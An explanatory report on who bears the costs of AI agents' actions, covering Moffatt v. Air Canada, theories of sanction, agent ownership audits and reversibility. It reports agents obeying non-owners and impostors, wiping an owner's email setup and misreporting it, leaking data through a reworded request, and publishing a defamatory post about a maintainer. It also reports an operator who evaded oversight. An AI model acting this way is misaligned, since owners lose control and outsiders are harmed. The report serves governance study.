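# Who pays for what an AI system does: how its costs fall on deployers, users and outsiders

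## Why an AI system cannot pay for what it does

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software with little supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, write code and move money, and some of those actions cause losses. A person who causes a loss can pay damages, go to prison or lose a job, but software has no money, liberty or reputation to lose, so people and organisations bear the losses from its mistakes. Deployers, auditors and regulators have to work out who bears these losses and whether that is acceptable.

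Writers on the subject often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page of the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer, bought two one-way tickets and applied for the discount within the week. After months of emails, the airline had admitted to "misleading words" but paid no refund.

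Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Later accounts, such as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute that phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's reading of the airline's case. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. He found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on to their loss, and ordered Air Canada to pay CAN$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

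So the airline paid for the chatbot's mistake, but not for all of it. Moffatt waited fifteen months, argued the case without a lawyer, and neither claimed nor received expenses. Rivers also made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour. He used $1,630.36 as the total of the two fares, which add up to $1,640.36, and he put one of the discounted fares he reconstructed at $474.23 when it comes to $464.23.

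### The parties and what they can lose

Cases like this one have up to four kinds of party. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer (some laws say "operator") puts the system to work and gives it access. The user gives the system a task, and may also be the deployer. A third party, or outsider, is anyone affected by the system who neither deployed nor used it. Air Canada was the deployer and Moffatt the user. Readers can't tell from the decision who the developer was, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

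Real chains are often longer. The Business Times column, by the deputy chief executive of GovTech Singapore, adds the companies that build the tools around the model, run the platform and host it in the cloud. In one of its examples, a user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it to get the data and leaks other people's personal information in the process. Those people are outsiders who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

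Of the losses an AI system can cause, money is the easiest to see and to move from one party to another. Legal penalties are a second kind. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns that in the United Kingdom a firm whose agent breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. People can also lose standing or work, as when a professional body strikes off a member who relied on a faulty system. Finally, some harm is never put right, because the victim cannot find anyone to claim from, the claim is too small to be worth the trouble, or no payment would repair it. Moffatt's lost months are an example, and the leaked data might be another.

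### What a sanction has to land on

Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, a 2026 preprint, argue that a court cannot punish an AI system itself, because a sanction needs someone or something to bear it. If a court could, it would matter less how the costs fall on people. The paper opens with the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The human safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' supervised probation, but nothing happened to the driving software.

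Hu and Rong call the missing element "consequence reception", which means that a sanction durably changes whatever produces the sanctioned system's future behaviour. Identifying the system that did the damage, or signalling to it that it did wrong, does not achieve this. Hu and Rong arrive at the requirement by examining the usual justifications of punishment. Deterrence works on someone who expects to suffer a later loss. Rehabilitation changes an offender's dispositions, so those dispositions must last. Retribution requires that whoever did the deed also bears the penalty, and incapacitation restrains the one who would otherwise offend again. Each justification assumes a continuing entity that acts, suffers the sanction and goes on.

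They call the signal "pain", but they mean only a mechanism by which a continuing system encodes a consequence and acts differently later. They leave open whether anything feels bad. Their best illustration is patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex, who can explain the rules of a gambling task and predict which choices will hurt them, but go on making those choices. A language model that writes a fluent paragraph about the harm it has caused might likewise understand the consequence without being constrained by it.

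Hu and Rong use the word "body" for anything that can receive pain in this sense, even if it is entirely digital. A body has to meet four conditions, and they think current agents meet none of them.

A body must be a bounded thing whose integrity the signal protects, or else "harm to this agent" refers to nothing. Current agents are assemblies of model weights (the numbers set in training that determine the model's output), prompts, tools, memory and credentials, and an operator can easily swap any of these. As further evidence, Hu and Rong cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), who reported a 100% success rate in getting past the safety training of leading models with simple attacks. That result seems to bear more on how well a model resists manipulation than on whether it has a boundary, since people have boundaries and can still be manipulated. The argument therefore depends on how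 easily an agent's parts can be swapped.

Signals also have to accumulate somewhere, so that the agent sanctioned today is recognisably the one that acted yesterday. An operator can clear or edit an agent's context window, the text the model can process at once, and can move its memory files to another agent. Copies can run at the same time, and a penalty on one does not affect the others. Hu and Rong cite tests by Pan and colleagues (2024) in which two openly available models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, but an operator can make copies without the model's help.

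Consolidation turns a single episode into a lasting change in structure. In animals, this change happens in the connections between nerve cells. In a deployed model the weights stay fixed, and what looks like learning during a conversation is text accumulating in the context window. A developer can train the model further, but this may damage what it has already learned. Hu and Rong cite experiments in which continued fine-tuning lowered scores on knowledge benchmarks to as little as 26% and safety training proved particularly fragile.

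The remaining condition is substrate response, which requires that the lasting trace govern what the system does next. "Substrate" here means whatever produces the behaviour. A deployer can type into the prompt that the agent has been punished, and the next few outputs may change, but deleting that line removes the punishment.

The failures of consolidation and substrate response both rest on the fact that the weights do not change in service. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Hu and Rong define an agent as the whole assembly, including prompts and memory, but look for lasting change only in the weights. A deployer who adds a permanent instruction never to promise refunds after travel has changed the assembly, and probably its behaviour. Hu and Rong's best answer is that such a change lasts only while the deployer chooses to keep it. That is a weaker conclusion than the "ontological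 mismatch" they claim to have found, but it is enough for their purpose, because whatever lasts of the lesson depends on the deployer.

### The objection from retraining

Developers and deployers do change their systems after things go wrong, so perhaps the systems learn from their mistakes. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. When Ars Technica looked at the airline's website after the ruling a year later, the chatbot appeared to be disabled. The Competition and Markets Authority tells firms to refine an agent's prompts or workflows quickly once they find a fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) counts reform among the main uses of sanctioning an AI, with the sanction serving as corrective feedback. It likens the assignment of blame in society to the way training methods turn corrections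 into changes in a model's parameters.

Hu and Rong grant that a training update changes what produces the behaviour. But they argue that the update does not affect copies made before it, and that the next round of training may overwrite it, so nothing guarantees that the entity that acted is the one that changes. This is right about identity but less convincing about prevention. Air Canada's next bereaved customer needs a correct answer about refunds, whether or not the corrected chatbot is the same entity as the one that misled Moffatt. The firm meets that need if it corrects the chatbot and keeps the old version out of service. Copies become a practical problem when whoever makes the correction cannot reach them. For example, a deployer that rewrites its own prompts does not fix the systems of other firms that license the same model.

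Retraining an AI system also does not change who bears the cost of its failure. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how different disciplines understand accountability and reports four remedies that the public expects after a failure: redress (correcting the error, or delivering what was due by other means), a sanction on those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. Retraining can provide the guarantee at best. Compensation takes money, which the model does not have. Someone must also decide to retrain the model and pay for the work, and firms mostly do so because they have suffered a loss or face the threat of one. Retraining therefore depends on a person or company that has already borne part of the cost, and without one, nobody has a reason to do it.

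Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise a different challenge in *How to Count AIs*. They respond to the objection that penalties work on people only because people feel fear and pain. An agent, they argue, is goal-directed: it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. They use "wants" in this purely behaviourist sense, so a system could respond to incentives without feeling anything. Hu and Rong could accept this, since they also set feeling aside. The dispute is over whether a penalty affects the part of the system that selects the next action. The answer determines how much we can hope for from the AI-run companies that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose.

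### Why passing the cost on is ordinary

An AI system's costs fall on people or organisations, which this report calls the relocation of consequence. The same has long been true of employees, dogs and tools. The Competition and Markets Authority tells British firms that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. In one of the 27 interviews for *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor made the comparison with dogs, saying that someone who is bitten sues the owner, not the dog. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* applies the point to tools such as cars. People usually hold the operator responsible when the car works as specified, and the manufacturer when the brakes fail because they were badly installed.

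Brakes can't be dismissed like an employee or learn like a dog, but nobody thinks this makes the rules on car accidents defective. An AI system's inability to receive a sanction is therefore not an injustice in itself. The accident rules work because the victim can find an owner or operator who has the means to pay and the power to stop the car, and because money or repair more or less restores what the victim lost.

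Hu and Rong agree that a person or company meets all four of their conditions, because losses reach it, add up and make it more careful. But they object that whoever bears the loss did not make the decision and usually could not have stepped in fast enough, so they set strict demands on any human who answers for an agent. They cite *Moffatt* as an example, saying that the airline had no real-time access to the language model that invented the policy. The decision does not fully support this reading. It never identifies the chatbot as a language model, and Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website and could have corrected or removed it. The airline might well have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy page, without anyone watching the conversation live.

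### When it becomes harmful

Two conditions turn an ordinary transfer of cost into harm. One is unowned authority. A system's authority consists of the permissions and credentials that let it act, together with the grant behind them. It is unowned when no identifiable person or organisation is both accountable for it and able to withdraw it.

Both halves of that definition are necessary, and writers on agents use "ownership" for either one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses it for the link between an agent and the human responsible for it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines the owner as whoever keeps the agent running and can stop it. A separate mandate covers what the agent may do on someone's behalf, so a vendor may run an agent whose mandate a customer holds. An agent can easily have an owner in one sense and none in the other. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common form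 of this, nominal responsibility, in which an organisation names someone as responsible on paper but gives that person no real authority to intervene.

In their main case, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, all under an identity that passed for human, and for more than a week nobody could identify who had started it. The maintainer, an outsider in the terms above, suffered the damage to his reputation, and by his own estimate about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. During that time he had no one to seek compensation from and could see no one with the power to correct the agent.

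The other condition is irreversible action, whose effects nobody can undo, or not before they have done their damage. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of someone else, without the owner's knowledge. A good backup would limit the harm to an outage, but without one the correspondence is lost. No backup can reverse a disclosure. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, imagine a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for comment, and an assistant that fails to recognise that only the in-house team should see it. Once outsiders have read the brief, the lawyer can apologise and the firm can pay compensation, but neither will make its contents confidential again.

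Moffatt's loss involved neither unowned authority nor an irreversible action. The airline was easy to find and could switch the chatbot off, and most of the loss was money it could repay. When authority is unowned, the loss stays with whoever first suffered it, and nobody has both the motive and the access to fix the system. When an action is irreversible, the owner may be known, solvent and willing to pay, but can only compensate the victim with money and correct the system for the next person, not restore what the victim lost.

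### An invented retailer

The same questions are easier to follow with figures. In this hypothetical example, an online retailer licenses an AI agent from another company. Every figure below is an assumption.

| Feature | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The agent's work | Answers customers, issues refunds, edits the order database |
| Volume | 2,000 actions a day |
| Fees for the agent | $60,000 a year |
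| The retailer's assets | $1.5 million |
| Human oversight | One reviewer, on an eight-hour shift |

The retailer is the deployer, and a customer who asks the agent for a refund is a user. Someone whose name and address are in the order database only because a friend sent them a present is an outsider. If the agent works every day of the year, it takes 730,000 actions, and the fee comes to about eight cents for each. The harm a mistake does is unrelated to that fee. The retailer can ask for a mistaken refund back, and it may be able to correct a wrong database entry from a backup, but it cannot retrieve a home address that the agent has given to a stranger. The retailer also cannot pay out more than it has. If claims exceeded $1.5 million and no insurer or other company covered the difference, the people harmed would bear the rest of the loss.

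## Finding out whose authority the system acts on

When the retailer's agent starts paying refunds it shouldn't, someone has to be able to stop it and someone has to answer for the money. An auditor can check whether those people exist before anything goes wrong. The auditor lists every credential and permission the agent holds and asks who granted each one, who can withdraw it, who would notice if the agent misused it, and who answers for the result.

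A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof that the agent may act, such as a password or an API key (a secret string that one program presents to another). The list should cover everything the agent can reach, which may be more than anyone intended. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* shared storage with the program that handled its email, so it could have edited the stored messages directly. The agent declined when a researcher urged it to change a bank account number in an email this way, but an auditor who listed only the intended permissions would have missed this access.

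The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, recommends a similar inventory in *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The inventory covers which agents a firm has, where they run, which systems and credentials they can use, who approved them and who owns them now. It makes sense to record the approver and the owner separately, since the person who approved an agent may have changed jobs.

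### Four roles behind one action

Every action an agent takes involves four roles. The actor is the agent that carries out the action. The delegator is whoever gave the agent the task or the power to act. The authorising mechanism is whatever allows the action, such as a valid key, a spending limit or an approval step. The accountable owner is the person or organisation that answers for the result and can withdraw the permission.

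One job title can appear to cover several of these roles when nobody fills one of them. Suppose a company's register names the operations manager as the owner of an agent. She signed the order form, so she is the delegator, but nobody does the owner's job. The finance department controls the payment account, and she has never seen the agent's logs. If the agent starts issuing wrong refunds on a Saturday, she will probably hear about it on Monday, and even then she can only ask someone else to stop it.

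People can also mistake the mechanism that authorises an action for someone responsible for it, as when an employee explains that "the system approved it". A valid key on a refund request shows that a program holding the key sent it, but not that anyone judged the refund to be correct.

### The retailer's refunds and database

Suppose an audit of the retailer finds the following. Like the retailer's figures, these details are assumptions.

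| Question | Refunds | Order database |
|---|---|---|
| What lets the action through? | A key to the retailer's account at its payment company | A login that can read and change every order |
| Who granted it? | The head of customer service | A developer who left last year |
| Who can withdraw it? | The finance manager | An outside contractor who has the only administrator password |
| Who would notice misuse? | The reviewer during the shift, or finance at the end of the month | Nobody, until a customer complains |
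| Who answers for the result? | The head of customer service | The operations manager, according to the register |

The retailer owns the refund permission because, as an organisation, it both answers for it and can withdraw it. Inside the company, though, different people have these two roles, which causes delays. If the agent spreads its 2,000 daily actions evenly over 24 hours, it takes about 83 an hour, or roughly 1,330 during the sixteen hours when the reviewer is off shift. Someone who spots a run of bad refunds in the evening must find the finance manager before anyone can disable the key. A simple fix could be to let the head of customer service disable it too.

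The database login is a bigger problem. The operations manager did not grant it, cannot withdraw it and would not know if the agent misused it. The contractor could disable it, but he isn't accountable for what the agent does and may not know that it uses the login. A customer can still complain to the retailer, but the retailer cannot stop the agent from using the database until it reaches the contractor. Until then, nobody owns this authority, so the auditor should write "nobody" in the last row rather than the operations manager's title, because a false entry would make the gap harder to fix.

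### How authority loses its owner

Some people deliberately build agents that have no owner, but authority can also end up without an owner through neglect, as it did with the retailer's database login.

An AI system can inherit its permissions from the computer it runs on. *Agents of Chaos* notes that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default use all the files, credentials and services on that machine. Whoever installs the agent grants all this access at once, perhaps without having thought about any of it.

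A developer who created a key for an agent may also leave the company, which then closes her account. The key may go on working, because it does not depend on her account, but nobody still at the company remembers what it was for.

An agent can also start another agent and pass on its own credentials. No person has then granted the second agent any access, and shutting down the first may leave the second running. *Agents of Chaos* describes something close to this with ordinary programs. A researcher asked an agent to watch a file for changes, and the agent started two background scripts with no instruction to stop, then reported that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge for a model. One agent also scheduled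 a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The researcher who started the exchange owned neither agent, so the cost fell on someone who had not asked for it.

Survey evidence suggests that many companies would struggle to complete the inventory. The best-known figures come from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), an online survey of 285 IT and security professionals conducted in September and October 2025. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. Another 32% had records that were not updated in real time, 32% planned to build a register within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions back to a human or a system in all their environments, while 46% could do so only in some. And 84% doubted that they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls.

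Strata Identity, which sells identity and access management software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The 84% doubted they could pass an audit, which doesn't mean they had failed one. It is also unclear what respondents counted as an agent. Only 40% said they had agents in production, yet 58% estimated that they had between one and 100 deployed. Pilots might explain part of the difference, but the alliance thinks its deployment figures reflect confusion about what an autonomous agent is.

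The answers about credentials help explain how keys remain in use after their owners are gone. In the same survey, 44% of organisations used or planned to use static API keys, which stay the same until someone replaces or revokes them. Shared service accounts, where several programs use one login, were also among the most common methods. A shared account's log shows what the account did, but not necessarily which program or person was behind it.

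In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published another survey, paid for by Token Security, which sells security for AI agents. The survey received 418 responses, according to *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026). Of the organisations surveyed, 82% had agents in their systems that they had not known about, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The Cloud Security Alliance says many of these agents outlast their original purpose. Both sponsors gain if companies worry about this, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the general finding that firms set agents up more carefully than they shut them down.

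### Agents that obey people who are not their owners

Even a complete register can mislead if the agent takes orders from someone who isn't on it. *Agents of Chaos* tested whether agents would do this. For two weeks around February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents running on OpenClaw. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and edit their own operating instructions. Each agent's owner was the person who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions, and everyone else was a "non-owner".

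One non-owner, Natalie, gave an agent named Ash a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole email setup on its machine, asked her twice to confirm and went ahead. Its owner, Chris, knew nothing about this until afterwards and had to reinstall the system by hand. The paper's discussion overstates the damage by describing it as the deletion of the owner's entire mail server, when only the local setup was gone. Ash had reported that the secret was deleted, but Chris could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

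Other agents ran commands and moved files for almost anyone who asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. A researcher who claimed to be in a hurry got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine unrelated emails. An agent named Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

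In another test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris". Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash treated the researcher as Chris, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

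The longest-lasting takeover began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added invented holidays, including one on which Ash was to try to make other agents shut down. Ash followed these instructions, removed people from the server when the document listed them as banned, and passed the link to another agent without being asked.

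*Agents of Chaos* concludes that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. People around an agent treat its nominal owner as responsible, but the agent does not reliably act as though it answers to that owner. The paper traces this partly to the way language models receive the owner's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text. The statement identifying the owner is also part of that text, and the model has no independent way to check it.

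The researchers were looking for failures and did not estimate how often they happen. They tried many attacks, did not record every failed attempt, and gave the agents more freedom than a careful company would. The agents also resisted some attacks well. Ash's software could have done better against the impostor if its instructions had included Chris's permanent ID as well as his name. The study does show that an owner can hold every formal power over an agent while someone else directs it.

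The inventory also needs to record who can send the agent instructions. For the retailer's agent, that is every customer. Someone who says he sent a present to a friend might ask for a full copy of the order to check a charge. An agent that would refuse a direct request for the friend's address might disclose it as part of the order, much as Jarvis disclosed the Social Security number. The friend would then be harmed because a stranger used a permission that the departed developer had granted.

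### An operator nobody could find

Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer whom the matplotlib agent attacked, tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts from February 2026. The project required a human who understood the change to stand behind any new code. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had picked up a small task that Shambaugh had written to help beginners join the project, so he routinely closed its request. The agent replied with a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. The post drew on his past contributions and on personal information from the wider internet, and it included made-up details.

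Shambaugh could see the actor and knew that GitHub had let it act by accepting its account, but he could not find the delegator or the owner. In his first post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, he wrote that whoever deployed such an agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice it was impossible to find out whose computer it was running on. OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own machines, and setting up an agent requires no proof of identity. He concluded that no central party could shut such agents down. That is true of the software, but GitHub could presumably have stopped the code submissions by suspending the account.

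He invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and asked them to post a unique key from one of the agent's accounts as proof. The test was clever, but it could show only that someone controlled the agent, not whom to hold responsible.

Using a reader's method, Shambaugh also reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing each step, but someone could still have told the agent beforehand to hit back at critics. Shambaugh acknowledged that this was unclear, but thought it mattered less than people supposed because either explanation was bad news.

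The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He had told the agent to schedule its own checks for mentions, find projects and submit code by itself. He also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This took away the developers' chance to notice the misuse, and the operator was barely looking himself. In messages that Shambaugh published, he said he had not ordered the attack or read the post before it went out. When the agent told him about comments on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Outsiders cannot check this account, but if it is accurate, he could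 have withdrawn the agent's authority at any time and chose not to supervise how the agent used it.

His coming forward did little to help Shambaugh, who now knew that someone could stop the agent but still had nobody to hold to account. The same week, Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. In that case, the outlet admitted the error and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh called this an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect.

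### The authority envelope

One proposal is to give each agent an "authority envelope" with a named human who answers for it. The envelope sets out what the agent may do, for whom, up to what limit and until when. Anything outside it needs a person's approval. Many of these ideas are familiar; *Agents of Chaos* cites a 2023 list of safe practices by Shavit and colleagues that includes limits on an agent's actions, human approval for high-stakes decisions, identifiers that lead back to a human, and a way to interrupt the agent partway through a task. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that a firm should be able to link every meaningful action to the agent, to whoever started it and to the permissions in force at the time.

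The retailer might let the agent refund up to $100, and only to the card used for the order. It might also let the agent read a logged-in customer's own orders, but not see other people's addresses. Both permissions would lapse after 90 days unless the head of customer service renewed them, and she could disable either one immediately.

The expiry date guards against neglect. If the head of customer service leaves and nobody takes over, the agent stops working on that date, and the company learns that nobody is in charge of it from a backlog of unanswered customers rather than from a leaked address. This works only if renewal takes some thought, because a busy manager may otherwise click "renew" every 90 days without checking anything.

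The spending limit reduces how much a stranger can take, because a customer who talks the agent into an improper refund can get at most $100 each time. The payment company and the database have to enforce these limits themselves. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instructions, so a limit written only in those instructions would have lasted until someone persuaded the agent to change it.

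Critics can object that putting a name on a register doesn't give anyone control over the agent. A company can enter any manager's name, and the agent will behave as before. The impostor's success with Ash suggests that a name can even make things worse. Ash was set up to identify its owner by the name "Chris", so the impostor only had to copy that name.

But the same study also shows what an owner can do when being called the owner comes with real power. After Ash published the names of six researchers without asking them, one of them pressed it for more and more concessions, until it agreed to leave the server altogether. Ash had been promising to leave for more than an hour when Chris stepped in and told it that the server was Ash's own. Ash immediately agreed to stay. Chris had the same formal power when Ash wiped its email setup, but he didn't know what was happening, so he couldn't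 use it.

The objection is therefore right about registers that record only a name, but it is weaker against an envelope whose owner receives alerts and can withdraw permissions. An auditor can test this by asking the owner to withdraw a permission during the audit and checking that the agent stops. It is harder to tell whether the owner could react in time during a real failure and has enough standing in the company to do so.

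The envelope also depends on the deployer being willing to set one up, and MJ Rathbun's operator had deliberately avoided oversight. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make them traceable to their operators, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce these rules. Platforms are probably the practical place to start, since an agent on a private computer still needs accounts elsewhere to submit code or publish a post. A platform could require a verified operator before giving an agent an account, and keep the operator's name private unless someone makes a serious complaint. Operators could still pass their agents off as human, so the platform would need a way to tell agents from people. That may be difficult even for an employer with access to its own logs. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey published in March 2026, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish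 their agents' actions from their people's.

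## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A named owner who can switch an agent off can prevent further mistakes but can't reverse those it has already made. So for each permission on the list, the auditor must also ask how a mistake could be corrected. The retailer can exactly undo a wrong change to an order if it has a copy of the old entry. It can correct other mistakes with money, such as by refunding a customer whom the agent overcharged by $40. Neither remedy works for the rest, such as the disclosure of the home address.

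### Grades of reversibility

Computer scientists made similar distinctions long before AI agents existed. The saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987, splits a long job into short steps and pairs each with another that offsets it if something later fails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the idea to agents and sorts their actions into four grades. Some actions change nothing in the outside world, and some can be reversed exactly. Others can't, but a further action can still leave things in an acceptable state. For the rest, no such action exists or it costs too much.

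Writers disagree about where particular actions belong. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible, yet a $40 refund usually makes up for a $40 overcharge. It also says a cancellation message can offset a mistaken notification, which is true of a meeting reminder but not of a message that tells an employee's colleagues about her illness.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the party acting must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions might provide the record but not the ability to write the earlier state back. An email fails the test once a customer receives it, even if the sender can delete it.

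The test is harder to apply to real tools. With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 stayed in their original class and 67 moved to a less reversible one. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A deployer has to settle both questions for its own systems because it can't do so from a tool's label.

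### When someone notices, and whose position counts

A mistake can become permanent because nobody notices it in time. Railway, a cloud hosting company, lets customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups but keeps them for a limited time, according to its *Backups* guide. A customer who discovers an error after the last good copy has expired can't restore the earlier version. Even a surviving copy becomes less useful with age. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after someone else had edited it, they recovered the original but lost the other person's work.

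Deployers can't count on the agent to report its own mistakes. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models database tasks that contained hazards. In at least a fifth of the trials where the agent did damage, it gave no usable account, usually because it used up its 15 turns before writing a report. Larger models may do better, but a deployer would need to test that.

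The table applies this to three mistakes by the retailer's agent, assuming the retailer makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days.

| Mistake | Noticed the same day | Noticed after two months | What may remain for the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 overcharge | The retailer repays $40 | The retailer repays $40 | Perhaps an overdraft fee |
| Wrong changes to 200 orders | Staff restore the old entries | The good copy has expired | Late or missing parcels |
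| An address given to a stranger | Nothing restores secrecy | Nothing restores secrecy | Lasting exposure |

The grade also depends on whose position the auditor considers. Suppose the agent cancels an approved $600 refund, and finance reinstates it five days later. The retailer's ledger is correct again, so the retailer may record the mistake as undone. But the customer needed the money for rent that was due during those five days. She has paid a late fee, and her landlord now has a missed payment on file.

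Waghmare and Sufi warn that a mistake may have further consequences even after a refund, but their definition of a compensable action allows any remaining difference that the acting party accepts. *Revisable by Design* similarly asks whether the result is acceptable under the revised instructions for the task. These definitions suit an engineer deciding whether an agent can continue its work, but not an auditor tracing harm, because the customer who couldn't pay her rent never accepted the remaining difference. The auditor should grade each action from the position of the person worst affected.

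### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic used Claude to classify each call from its context. Of these calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a customer.

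Anthropic acknowledges several limits. The study covers one company's models over a few months, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They saw each call in isolation, so they couldn't tell when a series of harmless-looking steps led to harm. They also couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones. A check against internal data showed that Claude's classifications sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. That figure is also an average over all calls, so it doesn't show how often anyone checked the irreversible ones. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

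The mix of work is the most important caveat for anyone who wants to apply the 0.8% elsewhere. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a programming task can involve many edits to the same file, each counted as a call and usually reversible. A customer service agent, by contrast, sends messages all day, and by Anthropic's own example each one is irreversible. The figure therefore reflects what agents were mostly doing in early 2026, and another deployer's share could be many times higher. Waghmare and Sufi placed 115 of their 536 tools, or 21%, in the least reversible class. Their draft labels cover the tools on offer, not how often agents use them, but they suggest that agents have many opportunities to do lasting damage.

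### What the mistakes cost in a year

A deployer can combine these considerations in an estimate of its expected unrecovered loss, which is the average yearly loss that nobody gets back:

Expected unrecovered loss = the sum, over all types of action, of number × error rate × (1 − share recovered) × loss per error

The retailer's agent takes 730,000 actions a year, of which 0.8%, or 5,840, are irreversible. Assume that it gets one action in 500 wrong, an irreversible error costs $300, and the retailer recovers 95% of the $20 lost in an ordinary error. Assume also a 0.5% chance each year of permanently losing the order database, which would cost the retailer and its customers $2 million in total.

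| Type of action | Number a year | Error rate | Share recovered | Loss per error | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible or repayable | 724,160 | 1 in 500 | 95% | $20 | $1,448 |
| Irreversible | 5,840 | 1 in 500 | 0% | $300 | $3,504 |
| Loss of the whole database | 1 year at risk | 0.5% | 0% | $2 million | $10,000 |

The total is about $15,000, and some 90% of it comes from fewer than 1% of the actions. A manager who looked only at the number of mistakes would misjudge where the cost comes from, because the agent makes about 1,450 ordinary errors a year and only about 12 irreversible ones. The most expensive item, losing the database, has about a 5% chance of happening over ten years, so a retailer could go a decade without trouble and conclude that the risk was imaginary. That loss averages $10,000 a year, but if it happened it would be $2 million, which is more than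 the retailer's $1.5 million in assets.

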